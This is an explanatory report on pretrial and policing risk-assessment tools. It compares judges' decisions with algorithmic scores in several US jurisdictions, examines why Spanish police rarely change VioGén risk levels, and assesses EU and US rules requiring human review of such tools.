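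The study is a weaker test of what a judge can learn in a courtroom, because judges in this city generally decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video from jail, the judge rarely asked questions, the prosecutor was almost never there, and public defenders said little. A defense lawyer who could explain a missed court date would have had little chance to do so. The judges had some facts the tool ignored, such as a detailed description of the charges and a pretrial officer's concerns, and most used those facts badly, but a judge who holds a full hearing might do better.

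### What the better judges did

About 10% of judges beat the tool. This was not just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. If one judge's misconduct rate relative to the tool was one point higher than another's in the first half, it was on average about 0.7 points higher in the second.

To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues classified judges as low-skill if they were at least 90% sure that the judge did worse than the tool, and as high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group therefore probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the tool. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above.

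The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for people with similar scores and records, so a court couldn't find its bad decision makers by looking at override rates. Experience, gender, race, political party and having a law degree didn't distinguish the groups either. The only background characteristic that did was police work. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

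The difference seems to come from how judges used facts the tool left out. Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people when the report noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and a person's finances.

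High-skill judges also outperformed a model trained to copy their decisions from the tool's inputs, while low-skill judges did worse than a model trained to copy theirs. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues had found that a model of the judges outperformed the judges themselves. The mid-Atlantic results suggest that this is true of most judges but not all, because a few add useful judgment that a model can't reproduce.

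Low-skill judges may also have been more easily swayed by unrelated cases. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, with no detectable improvement in misconduct. A different judge had usually released the arrested person, so the event gave little information about the next defendant. Release rates fell by 5.6 points for low-skill judges and barely changed for high-skill judges, though the difference between the groups is only borderline significant. The reaction was concentrated among non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 points.

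The high-skill judges' better results may have come partly from the conditions they set, not only from better prediction. At the same level of risk, they were 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. If treatment or supervision prevents some misconduct, high-skill judges would have lower misconduct rates even if they released the same people as low-skill judges. The study can't fully separate the two explanations. The difference matters because a court could copy the conditions more easily than it could teach good judgment.

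The high-skill judges, who beat the tool on accuracy, also tended to have smaller gaps between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. So the low-skill judges were not giving up accuracy for racial equality.

### Why the PSA did worse than the judge in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County trial to compare the judge's decisions with those the PSA alone would have produced. They counted a decision as an error if a person got cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or got a signature bond and then got into trouble.

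The trial offers another way to deal with selective labels, which works even with a single judge. Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the PSA, 600 people received signature bonds and behaved, and in 1,000 cases with it, 620 did. The two groups should contain the same number of people who would behave on a signature bond, so the PSA must have spared about 20 of them from unnecessary bail. Using this measure, the researchers found that seeing the PSA didn't significantly change how often the judge was right.

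Testing the PSA on its own is harder, because no group of defendants had their bail set by the PSA. Researchers know what happened whenever the judge chose a signature bond. They don't know what would have happened under a signature bond when the PSA recommended one but the judge set cash bail, which occurred in about 9% of the cases decided without the PSA. They therefore calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had. Even allowing for this uncertainty, the PSA would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge did. It would also have made more errors in total about missed court dates and new violent offenses.

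For violent offenses, this result is almost no evidence of how well the PSA ranks people. In the 943 cases decided without it, the PSA recommended cash bail for 344 people and the judge set it for 238. Suppose 50 of the 943, or about 5%, would commit a violent offense on a signature bond. A perfect tool that had to recommend bail for 344 people would include all 50 and make 294 errors. A judge who picked 238 people by lottery would make fewer errors simply because the lottery set bail less often. It would catch about 13 of the 50 and make about 263 errors, with 225 unnecessary bail decisions and 37 missed offenses (the figures are rounded).

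The result depends on treating both kinds of error as equally bad. The PSA recommended bail for 106 more people than the judge did. If 5% of them would have committed a violent offense, the PSA would have flagged about five more such people and recommended unnecessary bail for about 101 others. Someone who thought flagging one such person was worth more than 20 unnecessary bail decisions would prefer the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues designed their method to allow the two kinds of error to be weighted differently.

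The Dane County result still shows that following the recommendations automatically would have imposed cash bail on many people who didn't need it, and that the judge's freedom to depart from them prevented some of this harm. But the problem may be the local grid, which officials could have made more lenient without changing the scores.

### How much of the conflict remains

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

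| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Score developed and updated on local cases | PSA, with a local grid |
| Decision | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Strictness | Judge and tool release the same share | PSA recommends bail more often than the judge sets it |
| Measure of performance | Misconduct among released people | Both kinds of error, counted equally |
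| Decision makers | 62 judges | One court commissioner |
| Result | About 90% of judges worse than the tool | PSA worse than the judge |

Strictness probably matters most. It also determines whether it matters how a court weighs misconduct against needless detention. When a judge and a tool release the same number of people, whichever has more misconduct also has more needless detention, as the swaps example showed. The tool in the mid-Atlantic city therefore does better however a court weighs the two errors. In Dane County, the PSA and the judge made different trade-offs, so which one does better can depend on the weights. To compare them at equal strictness, researchers would raise the PSA's cutoff until it recommended bail for about 25% of defendants, as the judge did, and then compare the errors.

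The PSA may also have suited Dane County less well than the mid-Atlantic city's tool suited that city. The city tested its tool on its own defendants and updated it several times, while the Dane County evaluators suspected that the PSA predicted poorly there. How well a tool fits its setting seems to matter more than how sophisticated it is. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's points system with the kind of machine learning model used in New York, misconduct fell by only another 0.4 points, and the share of judges who did worse rose from 90% to 95%.

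Cash bail makes both comparisons harder to interpret. In the Dane County study, a defendant who paid $500 and went home the same day counts as having received bail, just like one who stayed in jail for months, so an error can mean a minor inconvenience or a serious loss of liberty. The mid-Atlantic study measured whether people actually got out, but 37% of those released had initially received monetary conditions. A judge who assesses risk correctly can still detain a low-risk person or release a high-risk one by misjudging how much bail they can pay. Low-skill judges did particularly badly in cases where they set money bail, so some apparently poor predictions of risk may be poor guesses about what people can afford.

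Finally, we can't learn much about judges in general from one commissioner. If judges elsewhere varied as much as those in the mid-Atlantic city, about one in ten would beat the tool, and the Dane County commissioner might be one of them. Similarly, we can't learn much about other courts from the larger study, because all 62 judges worked in the same city, with the same short hearings and the same tool.

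The evidence is therefore fairly strong that most judges in a system like the mid-Atlantic city's choose the wrong people to detain more often than they would by following a simple score. This supports narrowing their discretion, at least where judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct. The same evidence is much weaker for sentencing, where a judge may knowingly accept a higher risk because the defendant is young.

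The evidence also supports keeping some human control over how strict the tool's recommendations are. If judges regularly override recommendations in the same direction, as in Dane County, the court should consider changing the cutoff for everyone. If the correction is left to individual overrides, whether a person benefits will depend partly on which judge they get. Overrides based on facts about a particular person are harder to manage, because a few judges use such facts well but courts can't easily limit that freedom to them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the tool, but even with more than three years of data, they generally couldn't say with confidence which ones did.

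## Why judges and police follow or override a score

Judges and police officers often follow or override a score for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In Kentucky, judges required money bail less often once the state recommended against it, even though most had already been using the same risk levels. In Spain, police reportedly leave the computed risk level unchanged in 95% of domestic violence cases, but the system's rules and the officers' answers to its questionnaire may explain much of that agreement.

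### Protection from blame

Kentucky judges set bail by phone. A court employee described the case and could tell the judge whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). The state's 2011 bail law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk and did not change the scoring formula. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

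In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants. If recommendations mattered only as information about risk, this share should have changed very little.

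Part of that increase may have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required their use. To separate out the recommendation's effect, Albright looked at defendants close to the cutoff. People who score 13 and 14 pose almost the same risk, but only those who scored 13 got the recommendation. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". Albright therefore estimates that the recommendation itself added 6.2 percentage points. Judges had not used the risk levels in an estimated 20% of cases before the law, and adjusting for this could lower the effect to as little as 4.6 percentage points. Only 16% of people just above the cutoff avoided money bail, so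 the recommendation increased leniency in these marginal cases by about 30 to 40%.

The recommendation also changed decisions in cases where a judge could learn almost nothing new from a score. Among people who faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk factors, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less costly to the judge. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of pretrial misconduct if released without money bail, and that the resulting criticism would cost the judge 10 units. The expected cost of leniency is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which would cost the judge 3 units, so its expected cost is 1.5 and the judge chooses it. If a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, the criticism might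 cost only 5 units. The expected cost of leniency then falls to 1, and the judge releases the defendant without having changed their mind about the risk. (These numbers are made up.)

Albright did not measure blame directly, and the evidence that it influenced judges is anecdotal. The results are hard to explain if recommendations only give judges information, but judges might also have complied because they respected the legislature's policy or because an override took an extra step. Albright cites reports that New York City judges often said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for the district attorney's removal after someone given low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

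Fear of blame can't be the whole explanation. After the law took effect, Kentucky judges still required money bail for more than half of the people recommended for release without it, and they later used the recommendations less. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode most recommendations to detain, although releasing someone against the tool's advice should expose a judge to the most criticism.

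The findings also show how much depends on who writes the recommendation. About 90% of Kentucky defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched the judges' existing rate. With the same predictions, an even lower cutoff would have recommended leniency for fewer defendants than were already receiving it.

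### Why Spanish police rarely change the computed level

Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the man, the woman and any children, and the software computes a risk level. Each level has protection measures that police must carry out. By January 2025, police had made more than 7.1 million assessments covering more than 831,500 women, according to the Interior Ministry's current protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025).

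The 95% figure appears in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms. Eticas argues that officers are handing their judgment over to the system. But it had no access to VioGén's data and took the figure from a 2014 publication, so the figure is weak evidence of how officers use the current version. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

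Even if the figure is still right, officers may agree with the computed level because it reflects their own views. For *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a team led from the University of Valencia interviewed two police officers, who said that almost every item on the questionnaire requires a judgment. For example, the officer has to decide whether a man is excessively jealous. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may answer such questions to fit that view and then have no reason to change the result. The protocol also tells officers to complete the questionnaire as many times as necessary before they send the case to a judge, and only the last version goes into the file. A count of overrides would miss any influence officers have through their answers.

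The rules also let officers raise the computed level but not lower it, even when they think it is too high.

Officers may also learn from experience to accept low levels. Martínez Garay describes a study of 407 cases in which the software put 211 women at the lowest level. Only three of them reported new violence by the same man within three months. An officer who accepted all those ratings without thinking would have been right almost 99% of the time, and would probably never have learned to recognize the three exceptions.

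Raising a risk level also creates work. Police must normally reassess a medium-risk case within 30 days and a high-risk case within seven, and the higher level requires more protection. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the system less as their workload grows. This seems plausible, and if so, the busiest units may provide the weakest check on the software.

Officers who change a level can also expose their employer to legal blame. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the software computed a low risk to a woman and officers reduced it to "not appreciated", which was the lowest level at the time, without further inquiries. In 2020 Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry responsible for giving the woman inadequate protection. If the officers had accepted the computed level, they could at least have pointed to the software's result.

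The Interior Ministry has since launched a new platform, VioGén-2, which has been running since October 2024. A new protocol took effect on July 1, 2025, according to Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The protocol abolished the "not appreciated" level, which could suggest that a woman faced no risk, and left four levels from low to extreme. It also specifies that the software does not use machine learning and that the officer makes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system. In practice, an officer who disagrees can still only raise the level.

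Since 2019, the software has automatically raised the level of a low-rated case when a separate scale detects signs of very serious or lethal violence. This may protect women whose danger an officer would have missed, but it also gives officers another reason to assume that the software has already checked for the worst case.

Other officials can defer to the risk level without having seen how the police arrived at it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother who asked a judge to stop her children's father from seeing them. The judge refused, partly because police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both children. The rating was designed to estimate the risk of new violence against the mother, not the children, and VioGén had no specific warnings about children until 2019.

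### Useful facts and misleading ones

Officials also override a tool because they have, or think they have, information it lacks. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) studies police in England and Wales, who have to predict whether a domestic abuser will seriously reoffend. Unlike Spanish officers, they have little support beyond a questionnaire, which the researchers consider flawed.

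These predictions are hard to test because they can change what happens. If an officer predicts serious violence, police may protect the victim and prevent the violence, and the correct prediction will then look like a false alarm. The researchers adjusted for this problem and still found that officers predicted poorly, in some cases worse than chance.

Officers showed signs of several habits that could explain these mistakes. One is representativeness bias, which means judging a case by how closely it resembles a typical dangerous one and giving too little weight to how common such violence is. Officers also appeared to overreact to some information and to consider only part of what they knew.

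Using facts outside the questionnaire improved the predictions of more skilled officers and worsened those of less skilled ones. The mid-Atlantic judges split the same way, with a small minority beating the tool. A misleading fact can seem as persuasive as a useful one to the person who notices it. For example, one officer might be reassured by a man's calm manner, while another might ignore it and ask about earlier threats, and both would feel that they knew something the questionnaire had missed.

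Experience may not correct an officer's mistakes in judging danger. If police protect a woman and she isn't harmed, the officer can't tell whether the protection worked or she was never in danger. Officers could therefore become more confident over the years without becoming more accurate.

### Judges' own rules

A judge may also override a tool because it conflicts with a rule the judge already follows. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked how well simple rules could reproduce the decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas (the Houston area). They used 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025, mostly the more serious misdemeanors, in which the magistrate chose between cash bail and a personal bond, which lets a defendant go without paying.

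For each magistrate, the researchers built decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age, pending cases and past revocations of bail. Trees at most five questions deep matched 75% to 100% of each magistrate's decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21.

The data don't establish that the magistrates followed rules as closely as these figures suggest. Overall, the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so a rule that refused everyone would match most decisions. The researchers also left out cases that none of their good models could explain, which made up 2% to 33% of decisions, depending on the magistrate.

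When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed 94% of the time about defendants aged 24 or younger. A tool that treats youth as a risk factor, as the PSA does, would probably seem sensible to one of them and wrong to the other.

Some magistrates also reason in ways that conflict with a risk score. The researchers found that magistrates sometimes granted a personal bond to someone with a pending felony case because they expected that case to ensure punishment if the person reoffended. The PSA adds points for a pending charge, so a magistrate who reasons this way would override it repeatedly, without knowing anything unusual about the defendants. The study did not test how magistrates respond to a score, so this prediction is an inference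 from how they decide.

The researchers read the records for a sample of the unexplained cases and traced every one to a data error, a charge from outside the county, or details that came up at the hearing but weren't in the data. Judges who depart from their own habits may therefore be responding to real information. But the researchers did not examine whether those departures led to better outcomes.

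### Experiments with volunteers

In an experiment, researchers can change the advice while keeping the case the same. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi asked laypeople to predict whether real defendants would reoffend. Advice from a risk tool had only a small effect on their predictions. They followed it more when the researchers paid them to follow it, but not when the researchers paid them for being right or told them after each case what the defendant had done. This fits Albright's explanation because it suggests that people respond more to a reward for agreeing than to evidence about accuracy.

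In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen also tested laypeople. Participants predicted less accurately than the tool even when they saw its prediction, and they were bad at judging their own accuracy or the tool's. Someone who can't tell when a tool is wrong can follow it too much in some cases and too little in others. Seeing the tool's predictions also led participants to make higher risk predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

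Volunteers are a poor substitute for judges because they have no legal training, see a short description instead of a person, and lose at most a small payment for a bad prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that such experiments make it easy to compare people with algorithms but simplify the information real judges have. The results are better evidence about how people handle advice in general than about how often a judge would follow it.

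In a 2019 experiment, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave real judges a hypothetical case and varied whether the defendant was poor. Risk information made the judges less likely to incarcerate a relatively affluent defendant but more likely to incarcerate a poor one. So professional experience doesn't ensure that judges will treat the same score the same way for every defendant.

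### For whom people override

Much of the debate about race and risk scores has focused on the scores themselves. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to predict reoffending. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been misclassified as higher risk (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*). Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that the tool was fair because a given score meant about the same thing for both groups.

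Both claims can be true. Consider two groups of 1,000 people with different rates of reoffending:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 300 |
| Marked high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Marked high risk, and reoffend | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Marked low risk | 500 | 750 |
| Marked low risk, and reoffend | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Marked high risk, among those who don't reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

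In both groups, 60% of people marked high risk and 20% of those marked low risk reoffend, so the labels mean the same thing. But someone who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be marked high risk in group A as in the other group. More people in group A reoffend, so the tool must mark more of them high risk to keep the labels' meaning the same. Some of those people will be false alarms, and they make up a larger share of the people in group A who don't reoffend because there are fewer such people. A tool could equalize the false alarm rates by using a different cutoff for each group, but "high risk" would then mean something different in each.

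Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute the premise of this common objection because the data record arrests, so the difference in rates may partly reflect policing. They also argue that models like COMPAS worsen the bias in their data, and that correcting that bias need not make predictions of actual crime less accurate. If they are right about the data, the calculation in the table still holds, but only for rearrests, and equal rearrest rates would not show that the tool treats the two groups fairly.

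Even a fair score can lead to unfair decisions if judges override it more often for one group. In an earlier study of the Kentucky law, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without money bail for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

Geography widened the gap because judges in whiter counties changed their decisions more in response to the law, so white defendants were more likely to have a judge who followed the recommendation. This part of the disparity could have arisen even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike. These county differences may also help explain why Megan Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after she accounted for regional trends, although she measured who stayed in jail and Albright measured what bail judges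 set.

The unequal overrides don't prove that judges intended to discriminate. Judges may have heard facts on the phone that weren't in the data. But an audit of the score alone would have missed the disparity, because it arose after the score was calculated.

### When people rely on a score too much or too little

A good test of whether people rely on a tool too much or too little is what they do when its advice is wrong. How often they agree with it doesn't show this. Albright cites a study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl (2012) of sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence based on a worksheet. When someone made a mistake calculating the recommendation, the sentence tended to move in the direction of the mistake. This is clear evidence of over-reliance, because a judge who checked the worksheet would have had no reason to follow the wrong number.

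Over-reliance seems most likely where agreeing is easy, disagreeing brings extra work or blame, and the tool's mistakes are rare. VioGén's low ratings fit this description. An officer can accept hundreds of them without seeing a bad result, and the only change officers are allowed to make, raising the rating, adds to their workload. We lack evidence on how often officers raise the rating for women who later turn out to have been in danger, compared with how often they raise it for everyone else.

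Officials are more likely to under-rely on a tool when overriding it takes almost no effort and its advice conflicts with their habits or goals. In Kentucky, judges could override the advice with a few words on the phone. In Virginia, the tool gave young people high scores, which conflicted with judges' usual leniency toward them. Under-reliance can lead to more cash bail or less, because judges' habits can be stricter than the tool's advice, as in Utah, or more lenient, as in Dane County.

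## Whether legal requirements for human review can work

A legal requirement for human review ensures that someone can reject an algorithm's output, but not that they will reject the outputs they should. The main rules in Europe and the United States do little to check whether reviewers can tell which outputs to reject, and some US federal agencies treat having a reviewer as a reason to apply fewer safeguards. Review can still be valuable if it gives the people affected reasons for a decision and a real chance to object. But it can't show whether a tool does more good than harm, so governments also need methods such as trials and audits.

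### What the rules require

The best-known US ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). A judge who had seen Loomis's COMPAS score sentenced him to six years for fleeing an officer and taking a car, and the state court upheld the sentence. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, judges may consider a score when they decide whether to divert someone from prison, whether that person can live safely in the community, and what conditions of supervision to set. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. This distinction is hard to apply, because a judge who refuses to divert someone because of a high score has in effect used the score to imprison them.

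The Wisconsin Supreme Court said judges should explain that an offender's risk score is only one of many factors (MPR News, *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender*, 2016). It also required warnings about the tool's limitations to accompany each score (ProPublica, *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, 2016).

The European Union's AI Act contains an oversight requirement and, in Article 5(1)(d), a ban on AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling (automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone) or personality traits. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. It exempts systems that help a person assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime,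 according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 5.1(d)*.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban is narrow. The ban's wording doesn't seem to cover crime maps, which make predictions about places, or models like READI Chicago's, which predict who will be shot. The clearest target would be a police list that ranked people by their likelihood of offending, based only on their profiles.

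Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The high-risk category includes police tools that assess whether someone will reoffend or become a victim of crime. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027, so European police forces do not yet have to meet Article 14.

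US federal agencies must apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget known as M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must presume that this includes crime forecasts, risk assessments of individuals by law enforcement, and tools for bail, pretrial detention and sentencing. The memorandum does not bind the city police and county courts that use most of the American tools described so far.

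The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, training for operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. The impact assessment must compare the tool's expected benefit with the agency's existing process, and a reviewer from outside the development team must examine it. This goes further than most rules, but an agency can support its claim of a benefit with "qualitative analysis" and doesn't have to show that the people overseeing the tool catch errors. Agencies can also waive individual safeguards in writing, and small, short pilots are exempt.

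### When review becomes a reason for fewer safeguards

Adding a human reviewer has different legal consequences in Europe and the United States. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect whether a listed use is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. A developer therefore can't avoid the rules just by adding a human check. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, unless they profile people.

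M-25-21 also allows agencies to classify a tool as high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. But they can still use the phrase "principal basis" to argue that a tool doesn't qualify because a person makes the final decision. MeriTalk reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 51 high-impact uses and another 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not.

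Froude's opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026) gives the example of surveillance towers that alert border agents when they detect a person. DHS says the towers aren't high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. This argument is convincing for the towers. Froude's broader claim, that nobody can review an output without being influenced by it, is less helpful because it would apply to almost any tool and doesn't establish how large the influence is.

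The Office of Personnel Management made a similar argument about hiring in August 2026. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the agency advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants usually isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. It said human oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool, but considered the official's independent review to be the justification for the decision. This is reasonable if the review is independent, but agencies don't have to prove that it is.

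Withholding a tool's output in a random sample of cases would show how often it changes decisions. In Dane County and Utah, seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with its recommendations by about 6 percentage points. In a court with 10,000 defendants a year, an effect of that size would change the decision for several hundred people, yet an agency could argue that the tool has too little influence to count as a principal basis for decisions.

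### Green's argument against relying on review

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasized that officials keep their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output. Officials with discretion often use it badly, and the usual ways of making review more meaningful have disappointing results.

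Wrong answers can be hard to recognize. London police who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. In experiments, explaining an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. People also kept relying too much on automated systems after being trained and explicitly told to check them, which is a reason to doubt that the warnings required in *Loomis* have much effect.

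Green also thinks the reviewer's job is badly designed, because courts adopt a tool expecting it to predict better than judges and then ask the same judges to find its mistakes. Another difficulty is that the court in *Loomis* upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score, but a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

Green also argues that ineffective review makes weak tools look safe and shifts blame to junior staff. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the technology companies blamed the officers. Yet the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers may deserve blame for the arrest, but they did not choose the system.

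Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show in writing, before using a tool, that the tool is suitable for the decision and that staff make better decisions with it than without it. Developers would run lab studies of how people use the tool, first with volunteers and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's case. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

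The amount of automation would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the tool is. A reliable tool could make most of the decisions that need little discretion. Officials would decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is unreliable. They would also decide alone in mixed cases, unless careful tests showed that the tool helped them.

The evidence from courts supports much of this argument, but not its strongest version. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city added more mistakes than they corrected, but about 10% did better than the tool. In Dane County, the judge's discretion spared many people unnecessary cash bail. Green also cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. So review can work in some places, but an agency can't know whether it works in its own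 without checking.

The burden of proof also has a drawback that Green doesn't fully address. If a tool fails the test, the court may go back to judges deciding alone, and nobody requires them to prove that they decide well. Green correctly replies that rejecting a tool doesn't have to mean keeping the status quo, since other reforms exist, but a court won't necessarily adopt one. It would be fairer to compare judges using the tool with judges deciding alone, and to publish both results even if judges do better alone.

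### Reasons and appeals

Supporters of human review can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Suppose two courts each wrongly detain 50 of every 1,000 defendants. One tells defendants their scores and the facts behind them, gives a written reason for each detention, and hears appeals within two days. The other does none of this. The courts would rate equally in a study of their initial decisions, but most people would much rather be a defendant in the first.

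An appeal can also correct mistakes that a reviewer couldn't have noticed earlier. A judge looking at a score may have only the facts that produced it. On appeal, the defendant can point out that a conviction on the record belongs to someone else, or explain why they missed a court date.

However, a requirement for human review doesn't guarantee any of these benefits. In Utah and the mid-Atlantic city, a person made every bail decision, but defendants had little or no chance to influence it.

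Laws can directly require human review and a chance to appeal. M-25-21 calls for both, and for the review to be timely, but only "when appropriate". DHS said that an appeal process was not applicable to Answer Engine, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). A policy lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or unable to travel.

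Green objects that appeals come after the harm and put the burden on people who may lack the knowledge or money to use them. A court could reduce this problem by providing a lawyer or automatically reviewing every detention after a few days. It could also measure whether appeals work by recording how many people appeal, how long they wait and how often they win.

The people who chose the tool also have to be accountable. Under M-25-21, a named official must sign the impact assessment and accept the risk. This makes it harder for senior officials to blame everything on the officer who used the tool, though it doesn't improve the tool itself.

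### Other ways to oversee a tool

A randomized trial before rollout shows most clearly what a tool changes. Utah's courts set a standard for success in advance, while Chicago's police refused to randomize who went on their list and replaced the model several times without evaluating the new versions. The number of cases a trial needs depends heavily on the effect it has to detect. A rough calculation from the Utah figures suggests that about 900 cases in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change in judges' bail decisions. Detecting a one-point change in new offenses, from 16% to 17%, would take about 22,000 in each group.

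A law requiring proof that a tool reduces crime would therefore bar nearly every tool, including some useful ones, but requiring only a change in decisions could allow a tool that made them worse. A workable compromise would be to require that decisions change in the intended direction and that the trial rule out an increase in crime larger than a limit set in advance.

Override logs require far fewer resources. A count of overrides can show that judges mostly depart from a tool in one direction, as in Dane County. That pattern suggests the local grid needs changing. A log that includes race can also reveal disparities like those Albright found in Kentucky. But a log can't show which overrides were right, and override rates wouldn't have identified the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who overrode the tool about as often as the worse ones.

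Requiring reasons for overrides makes agreeing with the tool easier than disagreeing. Kentucky largely avoided this problem by accepting brief reasons, but these gave reviewers very little information. A court could ask judges for fuller reasons in a random sample of all cases, including those where they agreed with the tool. In Spain, a useful log would also need to keep every version of the VioGén questionnaire.

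Feedback on results might help reviewers improve, but it can also mislead them. Judges see outcomes only for the people they released (the selective labels problem). Hearing about the failures among them could make judges stricter without making them more accurate, as hearing about serious crimes seemed to do in the mid-Atlantic city.

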